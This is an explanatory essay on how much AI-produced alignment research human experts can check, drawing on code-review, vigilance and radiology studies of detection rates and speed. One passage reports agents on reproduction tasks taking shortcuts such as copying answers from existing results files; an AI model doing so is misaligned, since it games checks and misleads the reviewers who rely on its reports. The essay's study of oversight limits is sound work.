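# How much technical research a skilled human reviewer can check

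## What checking research involves and how it is measured

AI agents can now run an alignment experiment and write up the results within hours, and someone then has to decide whether to rely on those results. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and tests whether they do. Much of it consists of experiments in which a researcher measures a language model's behaviour, such as lying, changes how the model learns, and measures the behaviour again. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a trial in which AI agents did this work. One reason it gave for the trial was that proposing, running and checking fixes is still held up by limits on human researchers' time.

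Most plans for handing such work to AI keep human experts as the checkers. How well this works depends on how much one expert can check and how many errors the expert misses. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, treat this as an open problem. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name "limited attention and throughput" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, along with biased judgement, contested values, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the limits of the supervisor's own expertise. In another AISI paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that agents produce research faster than people do, so reviewers may come under pressure to hurry and so miss more errors.

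### Four ways to check one experiment

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method made a language model more honest. The report is twelve pages long and comes with two thousand lines of code. Its main result is that the model's score on an honesty test rose from 62% to 74%. A reviewer could do four quite different things with this report.

The quickest check is to read the report for plausibility, which might take an hour or two. The reviewer asks whether the method makes sense, whether the text agrees with the tables, and whether the comparison is fair. A reviewer reading this way will notice a summary that gives 78% where the table has 74%, or a missing control model with the same amount of ordinary training. They will not notice a bug in the scoring code, because it doesn't show in a well-written report.

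To find the bug, the reviewer has to verify each step from the model's raw answers through the code to the final figure. The scoring script might, for example, count every refusal as an honest answer, so that a model gets a higher score just by refusing more often. Checking every step is slow. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers and needed people to grade the attempts. Grading a single attempt took an expert tens of hours. Their grading scheme split the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper, and they estimated that an expert could grade each requirement in under fifteen minutes. At the full fifteen minutes, one attempt would take 104 hours. These graders also had a checklist, which took several weeks per paper to write with the help of one of the paper's authors, while a reviewer of new research usually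 has none.

Rerunning the work catches other errors. Starace and colleagues think it is infeasible to fully establish that code is correct without running it, and some failures are not in the code at all. If the reviewer repeats the honesty experiment from five random starting points and the average gain is two points instead of twelve, the reported result was mostly luck. The time needed depends on what the original researcher shared. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers under a three-hour limit. A fifth of the unaided sessions ran out of time. Every session with help from an AI agent finished, and the average time fell by more than half. Rebuilding an experiment from the paper alone takes much longer, at least several days for a human expert according to Starace and colleagues.

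Agents have reduced the work of rerunning a paper's experiments. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes twelve runs on four papers, with each run taking between 1.2 and 13 hours. But a reviewer who delegates a rerun must still check that it took place, because a matching number does not prove that the agent recomputed anything. Nadgir and colleagues went through the logs of agents working on an older set of 45 reproduction tasks and found that 20 of the tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying the right answer from an existing results file.

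Even if every figure in the honesty report is correct, the reviewer still has to judge what the result implies, and the test itself may be flawed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests presented as measures of honesty really measure accuracy, that is, whether the model's beliefs are correct. A model that had simply learned more facts would do better on such a test and lie just as often. (On their own test, which separates the two, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.) Rerunning the experiment would not expose this flaw, because the result would be 74% every time. The reviewer has to know the field and think about what the test measures, and it is hard to say how long that should take. The agents' results of August 2026 raise the same difficulty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the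 paper on that trial, acknowledges that its benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

So saying that an expert "reviewed" a piece of research means little unless it is clear which of these things the expert did. The word can describe reading five reports in a day or spending two weeks on one.

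### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Checking a scoring script and judging what an honesty score implies differ in kind as well as in the time they take. Alignment researchers call the first kind of task crisp and the second fuzzy, terms that Bowkis and colleagues take from Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has passed it. A fuzzy task has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph without trouble, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for doing it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, where human judgement goes wrong systematically and a second reviewer is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

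They think alignment research has an unusual number of these, because researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous model and wait to see what it does, so they have to measure something else and argue from it. Work on making models more capable is easier to assess in this respect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, observes that much of it comes down to the question "did this crisp, quantitative metric improve?"

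Experts in this field disagree a good deal on fuzzy questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and estimated that two of them would prefer the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. Excluding close calls as well raised it to 77%. These figures concern proposals, not finished results, and some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a researcher misreading the text. Still, they make it doubtful that one expert's verdict can settle a fuzzy question.

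Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. Leike agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but says researchers can already measure progress in many parts of the field. For example, in automated auditing, one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model grades the transcript. Leike adds that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing. Bowkis and colleagues, however, note that apparently crisp work is full of small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not think to look for.

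A good metric shows clearly whether a model's score went up, but how much weight the score deserves remains unclear. Whether anyone should rely on the model depends on that weight.

### Detection rate, speed and coverage

An error, for the purpose of measuring review, is anything in the work that a competent reviewer would want corrected. Software engineers say "defect". The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a review finds. The review rate is the amount of material the reviewer reads per hour, in lines of code or pages. Throughput is the amount of work a reviewer can check in a given period at a stated detection rate, and the last condition matters, because anyone can turn pages quickly. Coverage is the share of all the output that any human reviews. A simple relation connects them:

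errors found = volume reviewed × errors per unit × detection rate

A reviewer's detection rate, the share of defects they find, depends on how fast they work. If a reviewer works for *t* hours at *r* lines per hour, on code with *d* defects per line, and has a detection rate of *p*(*r*), they find *t* × *r* × *d* × *p*(*r*) defects. When the hours and defects per line are fixed, the number found depends only on *r* × *p*(*r*). Doubling the speed therefore raises the number found only if the detection rate stays above half of what it was.

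Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to spend on 10,000 lines of code that contain 200 defects, or 20 per thousand lines. At 200 lines an hour, the reviewer finds 55% of the defects in the code they read. This figure is realistic, since Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* that individual reviewers working at that pace or slower caught more than half of the defects in code. Suppose also that the share drops to 25% at 400 lines an hour, a figure invented for this example.

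| | 200 lines an hour | 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read in ten hours | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Coverage | 20% | 40% |
| Defects in the lines read | 40 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 55% | 25% |
| Defects found | 22 | 20 |
| Defects missed in the lines read | 18 | 60 |

The faster reviewer covers twice as much code but finds slightly fewer defects, and 60 defects remain in approved code, up from 18. A manager who tracked only coverage would see an improvement. A better measure is coverage multiplied by detection rate, which gives the share of all defects that review catches if the lines read are typical of the rest. Here it falls from 11% to 10%.

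Working faster does not always reduce detection this much. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of radiologists who look for growths in scans of the colon, found that radiologists who took 16% longer over a normal scan had a detection rate only 1% higher. If that trend held, a radiologist who took half the time would detect roughly 5% fewer growths per scan but nearly twice as many per hour. However, the study compared different radiologists, and the faster ones may be better at the job, so it does not show how detection changes when the same radiologist has to work faster. How steeply *p*(*r*) falls has to be measured for each kind of work.

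The relation leaves out severity and false alarms. A mistyped symbol and an invalid proof count equally in it. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a perfect detection rate but be useless, so careful studies also report a review's precision, the share of reported errors that are real.

### Seeded errors and field records

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find. One way to know is to run a seeded-error experiment, in which the researcher inserts errors into a piece of work, gives it to reviewers and counts how many they report. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors across ten psychology papers. The reviewers were AI systems, but the method is the same for people. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30.

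Those percentages are exact, but they depend partly on which errors Litvak planted. The systems found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made harder errors, in part by deleting necessary information instead of inserting something false. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions, so every score would probably have been lower if Litvak had planted more of them. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the ones researchers make themselves. The papers also had flaws before Litvak added any, and Litvak did not check whether the systems' other comments were correct, so the experiment gives no precision figure.

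Field records, such as a company's log of the defects its inspectors found or a later audit of papers that referees had passed, have the opposite strengths. The errors come from real work, but the record contains only the ones that somebody noticed. If an inspection finds five defects, there may have been five in total or fifty. An audit of published papers can show the errors that referees missed, but not the ones they caught and the authors then fixed, so it cannot by itself give the referees' detection rate.

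*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to test an AI checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI papers. In the field half of the study, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged items and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Precision doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of them.

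If 83% of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper are real, and these make up 60% of all the mistakes present, the average paper contains roughly six and a half. This estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is the main weakness of every seeded experiment. The 83% figure also comes from papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious, and these may not be typical.

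Both methods need someone who can say for certain what counts as an error. Bianchi and colleagues met this need by leaving out matters of opinion such as novelty and importance. Litvak allowed more judgement by including errors about whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, which was the fault in the honesty test. An experimenter can plant a fault like that when the right answer is already known. On questions where experienced researchers agree 53% of the time, there is no agreed answer to score a reviewer against, so measured detection rates come almost entirely from questions with clear right answers.

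## Reading speed and missed defects in code inspection

The 200 lines an hour in the example above is a recommended reading speed for code. Such recommendations go back to IBM in the 1970s. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a procedure for reading programs in a group, with a timetable for each step. Many later rules for reviewers' reading speed come from that timetable, though the evidence for them is mixed.

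### Fagan's inspection

Fagan's inspection team normally has four members: the program's designer, coder and tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the inspection. For a new design, the team starts with an overview of the material, which Fagan thought was unnecessary for code.

Each member then prepares alone, reading the code at about 125 lines an hour to understand what it is meant to do. They also study a ranked list of the errors that recent inspections found and a checklist of clues for spotting them. The team finds most errors in the next step, the meeting. A reader, usually the coder, explains the code to the team in their own words at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the team moves on. The team may not look for solutions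 during the meeting, because Fagan believed a team works best with one objective at a time.

Afterwards the author fixes the errors and the moderator checks each fix. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan limited meetings to two hours each and two a day because he had noticed that most teams find fewer errors after two hours but recover after doing different work for a while.

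Inspection at these rates takes a lot of labor. For every thousand lines, each member spends 8 hours preparing and 6.7 hours in meetings. A team of four therefore spends about 59 person-hours, excluding fixes, or one person-hour for every 17 lines. Fagan's own total for systems programming (operating systems and similar software) is 90 to 100 person-hours including fixes, apparently per thousand lines.

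At the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections of one business program found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later testing found eight more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use turned up no others, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In one systems project, the figure was about two-thirds. Both percentages leave out errors that nobody noticed, and both combine the results of a design inspection and a code inspection.

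Aetna's teams also worked much faster than the timetable. They prepared at 709 lines an hour and covered 539 lines an hour in their code meetings, and Fagan still called the inspections "very thorough". Business programs may be easier to read than operating systems. But Fagan never had teams inspect the same code at different speeds. He offered the slower rates as initial scheduling estimates, which projects should replace once they had their own data.

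### The Cisco study

Few companies now hold meetings like Fagan's. A reviewer usually reads a proposed change alone on screen and types comments beside the lines. The best-known limits for this lighter kind of review come from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear, which made the review tool they used, also analysed the tool's data and published the results, and it had a commercial interest in them because it sells review software.

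In its CM Crossroads summary, SmartBear recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the absolute maximum. It also advises reviewers to read more slowly than 300 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most. According to SmartBear, a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Cisco's developers can't have kept to the 200-line limit very closely, since their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. A few enormous changes might account for that average.

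The tool recorded lines and hours automatically, but defects were harder to count. Conley (2009), in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a commentary on SmartBear's full chapter, explains that the analysts did not fully trust the defect records in the database, so they read the discussions from a random sample of 300 of the 2,500 reviews. They counted a defect whenever the code changed in a way it would not have without the review. By this definition, reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but they found none in 61% of the reviews.

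Like other field records, the Cisco data don't show what share of the defects reviewers found. SmartBear measured a review's effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. But a low density can also mean the code was clean, and large changes may contain more routine lines with few defects to find, such as a renamed variable repeated across many files.

The sixty-minute limit rests partly on a faulty inference. SmartBear argued that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But a reviewer who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour follows both rules and takes two hours. SmartBear also cited its own data and other research as evidence of a decline after 60 to 90 minutes, and the limit depends on that evidence alone.

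### Defects per line and defects per hour

The Cisco data contain another result that changes the meaning of the first two limits. Reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. SmartBear's guideline figure is about 15 an hour. The quantities are linked:

defects found per line = defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

If a reviewer finds the same number of defects per hour at any speed, they must find fewer per line when they read faster. They must also find fewer per line on larger changes, unless they spend proportionally longer on them. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who always finds 15 defects an hour, first spending half an hour on every change and then reading every change at 200 lines an hour.

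| Lines in the change | Found in half an hour | Per 1,000 lines | Time at 200 lines an hour | Found in that time | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 75 | 30 minutes | 7.5 | 75 |
| 400 | 7.5 | 19 | 2 hours | 30 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 hours | 75 | 75 |

If the reviewer spends half an hour on every change, defect density falls by nine-tenths from the smallest change to the largest, even though the reviewer is equally productive throughout. Density doesn't fall at all when review time grows with the size of the change. SmartBear's own explanation is similar. It says reviewers don't want to spend weeks on a large change, so they do a worse job on each file.

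The same arithmetic explains the speed limit. According to Conley, 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour while reading 450 lines an hour finds 33 per thousand lines, close to the study's average of 32. A reviewer who finds the same number of defects an hour but reads much faster will therefore fall below the average. The threshold does not mark a point at which reading suddenly fails.

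The yield probably wasn't constant, though. Most of the sampled reviews found nothing, so their yield was zero. The claim is based on the finding that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour at every size, which is only an upper limit. Conley also reports that the analysts saw no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it. If so, larger changes got more time, and a constant yield would have kept the density level. Since the density fell, at least one of these findings must be less exact than it sounds.

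The Cisco data support a limited version of the claim that large changes overwhelm reviewers. In practice, developers found fewer defects per line when reviewing large changes. Someone who spread a 1,000-line change over five one-hour sessions might do just as well as on ten small changes, but the study made no comparison that could test this. Limiting the size of changes may still help, because reviewers are more likely to give a short change the time it needs.

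### Developers reviewing their own programs

A researcher needs many reviews by developers of known ability to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the person. Kemerer and Paulk analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which each developer normally writes ten programs and logs every hour and every defect. Review speed still made a significant difference after their statistical models allowed for the developer's ability and other features of how each person worked. Developers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and, as mentioned earlier, half or more of those in their code.

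An earlier dissertation on similar course data, Paulk's *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), compared code reviews slower and faster than the limit of 200 lines an hour. The slower reviews found 52% to 55% of the defects on average, depending on the programming language and the treatment of outliers. The faster ones found 42% to 44%. In Paulk's regressions, each extra hour spent per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate two to four percentage points higher. Slowing down from 200 to 100 lines an hour adds five hours per thousand lines, so it should raise detection by 10 to 20 points if the trend holds that far.

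This decline is much gentler than in the earlier example, which assumed that detection would drop to 25% at 400 lines an hour. It is also gentler than if developers found the same number of defects per hour at any speed, since the detection rate would then halve whenever the speed doubled. A developer who went from 200 to 400 lines an hour would detect about 43% of defects instead of about 53%, but would find roughly 60% more defects per hour. Reading faster would therefore help if the aim were to find as many defects as possible in a working day, but not if it were to make one particular program safe, because the share missed would rise from 47% to 57%.

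Paulk found no threshold at 200 lines an hour or at any other speed. The share of defects caught varied enormously from one review to the next, with clusters at 0% and 100%. Speed, ability, program size and coding time together explained only about a tenth of that variation. A manager therefore can't tell much about what a review caught just from knowing that the reviewer kept to the recommended pace.

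The main limitation is that these developers were reviewing their own course exercises. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, whereas Fagan's inspectors spent eight hours per thousand lines learning this. But a developer who misunderstood the task while writing the program will probably misunderstand it again while reviewing. The developers also reviewed their code before compiling it, so the defects include slips the compiler would have caught.

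Results from working teams are less consistent. Paulk also had records of 162 code inspections from one mature industrial project. Inspections that exceeded the speed limit, here 250 lines an hour, found 72% of defects, and slower ones found 61%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one had little effect. Teams may also have hurried through code they knew well.

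*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) reports on a larger set of records, 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects, covering requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. Inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort, the same trade-off as in Paulk's course data. The benefit came mostly from older projects. Before 1995, inspections at the recommended pace found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and only 23 of these later inspections had kept to the recommended pace.

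### Where in a change reviewers stop finding defects

An average detection rate for a whole change doesn't show differences between its files. Review tools list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most people start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether files further down get a worse review, using 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had any review comment from a person. Among those with two to ten files, later files drew fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether a file was a test. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed the data and put the drop at around 16% per file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many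 comments as the first.

Comments show where reviewers were active, but a file with none may be correct. To measure defect detection directly, Fregnan and colleagues ran a seeded-error experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. One was a corner-case error that gave customers at membership level 2 no discount instead of 10%. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into the wrong branch and overcharge for shipping to the UK. About half the participants saw the files in the opposite order.

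| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the corner case, the odds of finding the defect were 64% lower in the last file. The detection rate fell by less, about two-fifths, because odds are the ratio of reviewers who found the defect to those who didn't. For the missing break, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show why the two differ. Perhaps reviewers can spot a missing break at a glance but have to compare the code with the comment above it to notice the corner case. Reviewers did spend less time on the end of the change, with the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

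About half of the participants missed each defect, and 30 of the 106 missed both, even though both defects were common Java mistakes. The change was also close to SmartBear's preferred size, with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Neither experience nor total review time made a significant difference to whether a participant found the corner case. This is only weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because participants chose their own pace and some may have gone slowly because they were struggling.

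*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects to see whether a file's position affects how often its bugs get past review. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, rising to 61.5% in thirtieth position. The difference is real but small, and the measure is crude. Fixes were identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in a commit message, and in a busy project the next fix to a file may have nothing to do with the change before it.

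Reviewers paid less attention to each file in larger changes. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to twenty cuts those odds by four-fifths. Missed bugs were most common in the smallest changes, affecting over 60% of files in changes of two or three. The rate fell to 35% in changes of ten files and rose again to over 59% in the largest group. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, so a manager can't treat many comments as evidence that the code is sound. This may be because difficult files attract both comments and bugs.

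Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether file order makes them miss defects. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same group, 57.6% said that alphabetical order makes them switch context more and adds to fatigue. Nearly two-thirds were worried that it makes them miss bugs or were unsure whether it does. But in Fregnan's experiment, more than 70% of participants denied that position had affected them, even for the corner-case defect, where it clearly had. Surveys like the earlier one record how tiring developers find a review, but they can't replace a count of the defects reviewers missed.

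### From lines of code to reviewer-hours

These studies allow a rough conversion from lines of code to hours of expert time. The units don't match exactly, because Fagan didn't count comment lines and other studies may have. The percentages for the two team inspections also include errors caught in an earlier inspection of the design.

| Kind of review | Reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines | Share of known defects found |
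|---|---|---|
| Four people at Fagan's planning rates | 59 | About two-thirds in one systems project |
| Three to five people at Aetna's speed | 10 to 16 | 82% in one program |
| One developer, own code, 200 lines an hour or slower | 5 or more | 52–55% |
| One developer, own code, faster than that | Under 5 | 42–44% |
| One reviewer at SmartBear's upper limit of 500 lines an hour | 2 | Not measured |

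One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need ten hours for the two thousand lines of code behind the honesty experiment. Under Fagan's limit of four hours a day, that is two and a half days for a single report. A full inspection by four people at his planning rates would take 117 person-hours. Both estimates cover only reading the code, not rerunning the experiment or judging what it means.

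Nearly all of these figures come from people reviewing code that people wrote. The most obvious difference with code written by an AI agent is volume. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week, and the code to review grows from 2,000 lines to 4,000, still with 20 defects per thousand lines. At Paulk's averages, and assuming the average for fast reviews holds at 400 lines an hour, the reviewer goes from finding 21 of 40 defects to finding 34 of 80. Missed defects rise from 19 to 46, even though finding 13 more defects looks like better reviewing.

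Another difference is that the detection rates of 42% to 55% come from developers who had written the code themselves, while reviewers of an agent's code have not. Like Fagan's inspectors, they have to spend time working out what the code is for, in addition to searching for defects. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours will either read less of the code or understand it less well.

Agents can also supply a fluent explanation with every change, and the Cisco study includes a dispute about how such explanations affect review. In about 15% of its reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. SmartBear concluded that writing the notes had led authors to find and fix their own mistakes first. It cited a sample of 300 such reviews, in which reviewers often disputed the notes or raised problems elsewhere in the code. Conley suspected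 instead that reviewers stop looking for faults when the author leads them through the code, and wanted to know how often they had found defects in the lines the author had explained. SmartBear did not publish that figure. A seeded-error experiment could test the effect directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty code, one group with the agent's explanation and the other without it.

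## How fatigue and rare errors reduce what reviewers notice

A reviewer who reads at a sensible pace can still miss defects because they are tired or because they have stopped expecting to find any. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1940s, mostly with people who watched simple displays, searched luggage or read medical scans. Not all of the findings carry over to code and proofs, which are very different material.

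### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they were on watch, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published the main experiment in 1948.

Shalev describes the set-up in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like a clock hand. It moved the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. About 1% of its movements were skips. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

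People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while they kept watching, but a half-hour break restored their performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged people to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) attributes this rise to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be attentive had no effect.

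This decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy in Mackworth's test fell about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, the whole drop came within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it within the first 15. If code reviewers declined on the same schedule, a rule that stops them after an hour would come too late to prevent most of the drop.

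Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. According to Helton (2015), the leading view is arguably that continual processing tires people and uses up their mental resources. This fits the finding that harder tasks and lack of sleep both make the decline steeper. The rival view is that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for this view too. People report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and they do better when the task is more varied or engaging. One experiment found a decline under light and heavy mental loads but not under moderate ones, though other experiments have not always replicated this result.

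If hard thinking uses up attention, someone checking a difficult proof should tire faster than Mackworth's observers did watching a clock. But if attention lapses because of boredom, the proof may hold the reader's attention better.

### Lower sensitivity or a stricter threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might report fewer errors. The reviewer may have become worse at telling errors from sound work, or less willing to report doubtful cases.

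Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 short passages, 100 of which contain an error. Each passage arouses some level of suspicion. The faulty ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer reports a passage whenever their suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The strictness of the threshold, *c*, is its distance above the midpoint between those averages. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

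detection rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The table starts with a fresh reviewer and then changes one quantity at a time.

| | *d′* | *c* | Errors found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | 2 | 0 | 84 | 143 |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69 | 278 |

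The reviewer finds 69 errors in both of the lower rows, so the false alarms are needed to tell a stricter threshold from lower sensitivity. A reviewer with a stricter threshold still suspects the 15 lost errors and could recover them by reporting doubtful cases, though this would also produce more false alarms. If a reviewer with lower sensitivity reported more, the additional reports would mostly be false alarms.

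Klein and Feltmate trace a long argument over whether the vigilance decrement is a loss of sensitivity or a change in threshold. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies containing 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 in units of the unexplained variation in scores. Earlier reviews had mostly attributed the decrement to a change in threshold, and held that sensitivity fell only in fast tasks in which people compare each signal with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues found that it fell in many other tasks as well.

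Critics think some of that loss is an artefact. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that people in these tests often raise almost no false alarms. When their threshold for responding becomes stricter, the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. They gave some participants a few misleading words for other creatures, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the words, but when they compared only the targets with the misleading words, sensitivity held steady and only the threshold changed.

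The newest evidence also favours a shift in threshold over a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people judge whether each image in a stream stayed on screen for a short or a long time. Over blocks of about five minutes, participants' threshold became stricter, with no detectable change in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of sensitivity as an artefact.

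People may start a session expecting more signals than there will be, then become stricter about what they report as a signal as they learn how rare signals are. If so, part of what looks like fatigue is a response to rarity.

### Workload in radiology

Radiologists are a better comparison for expert reviewers than people watching a clock. The colon-scan study mentioned earlier compared different people, but a small experiment tested the same five radiologists at two speeds. Each read 12 examinations at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of the 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of the 60 at double speed. Because they read twice as many cases an hour, their major misses per hour rose more than fivefold. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites a much lower estimate, that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking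 something by 25%.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error. Some of that gap would appear even if every scan carried the same risk, because radiologists who read more scans have more chances to make a mistake. Errors in the study did not rise significantly towards the end of the day. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists averaged 25.8 minutes per scan on 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the control scans. But difficult scans take longer and also cause more errors, which could hide the effect of hurrying.

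Evidence on long shifts is somewhat clearer. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between hours 10 and 12. In CT angiography and MRI, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, it was nearly the same, at 0.13% and 0.14%. At the hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, so the lighter load may have made up for tiredness.

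These rates can be compared only within a study. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, senior doctors found major discrepancies in 1.8% of the overnight scans they reviewed, nearly eight times the 0.23% overnight rate for CT angiography and MRI. The residents who first read the scans were still in training, and the definition of a major discrepancy may also have differed between the studies.

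Some regulators limit the workload directly. In the United States, federal laboratory rules allow a cytology screener, who looks for abnormal cells on microscope slides, to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves just under five minutes per slide. Airport rules in Europe usually allow a screener to watch baggage images for no more than 20 to 30 minutes without a break.

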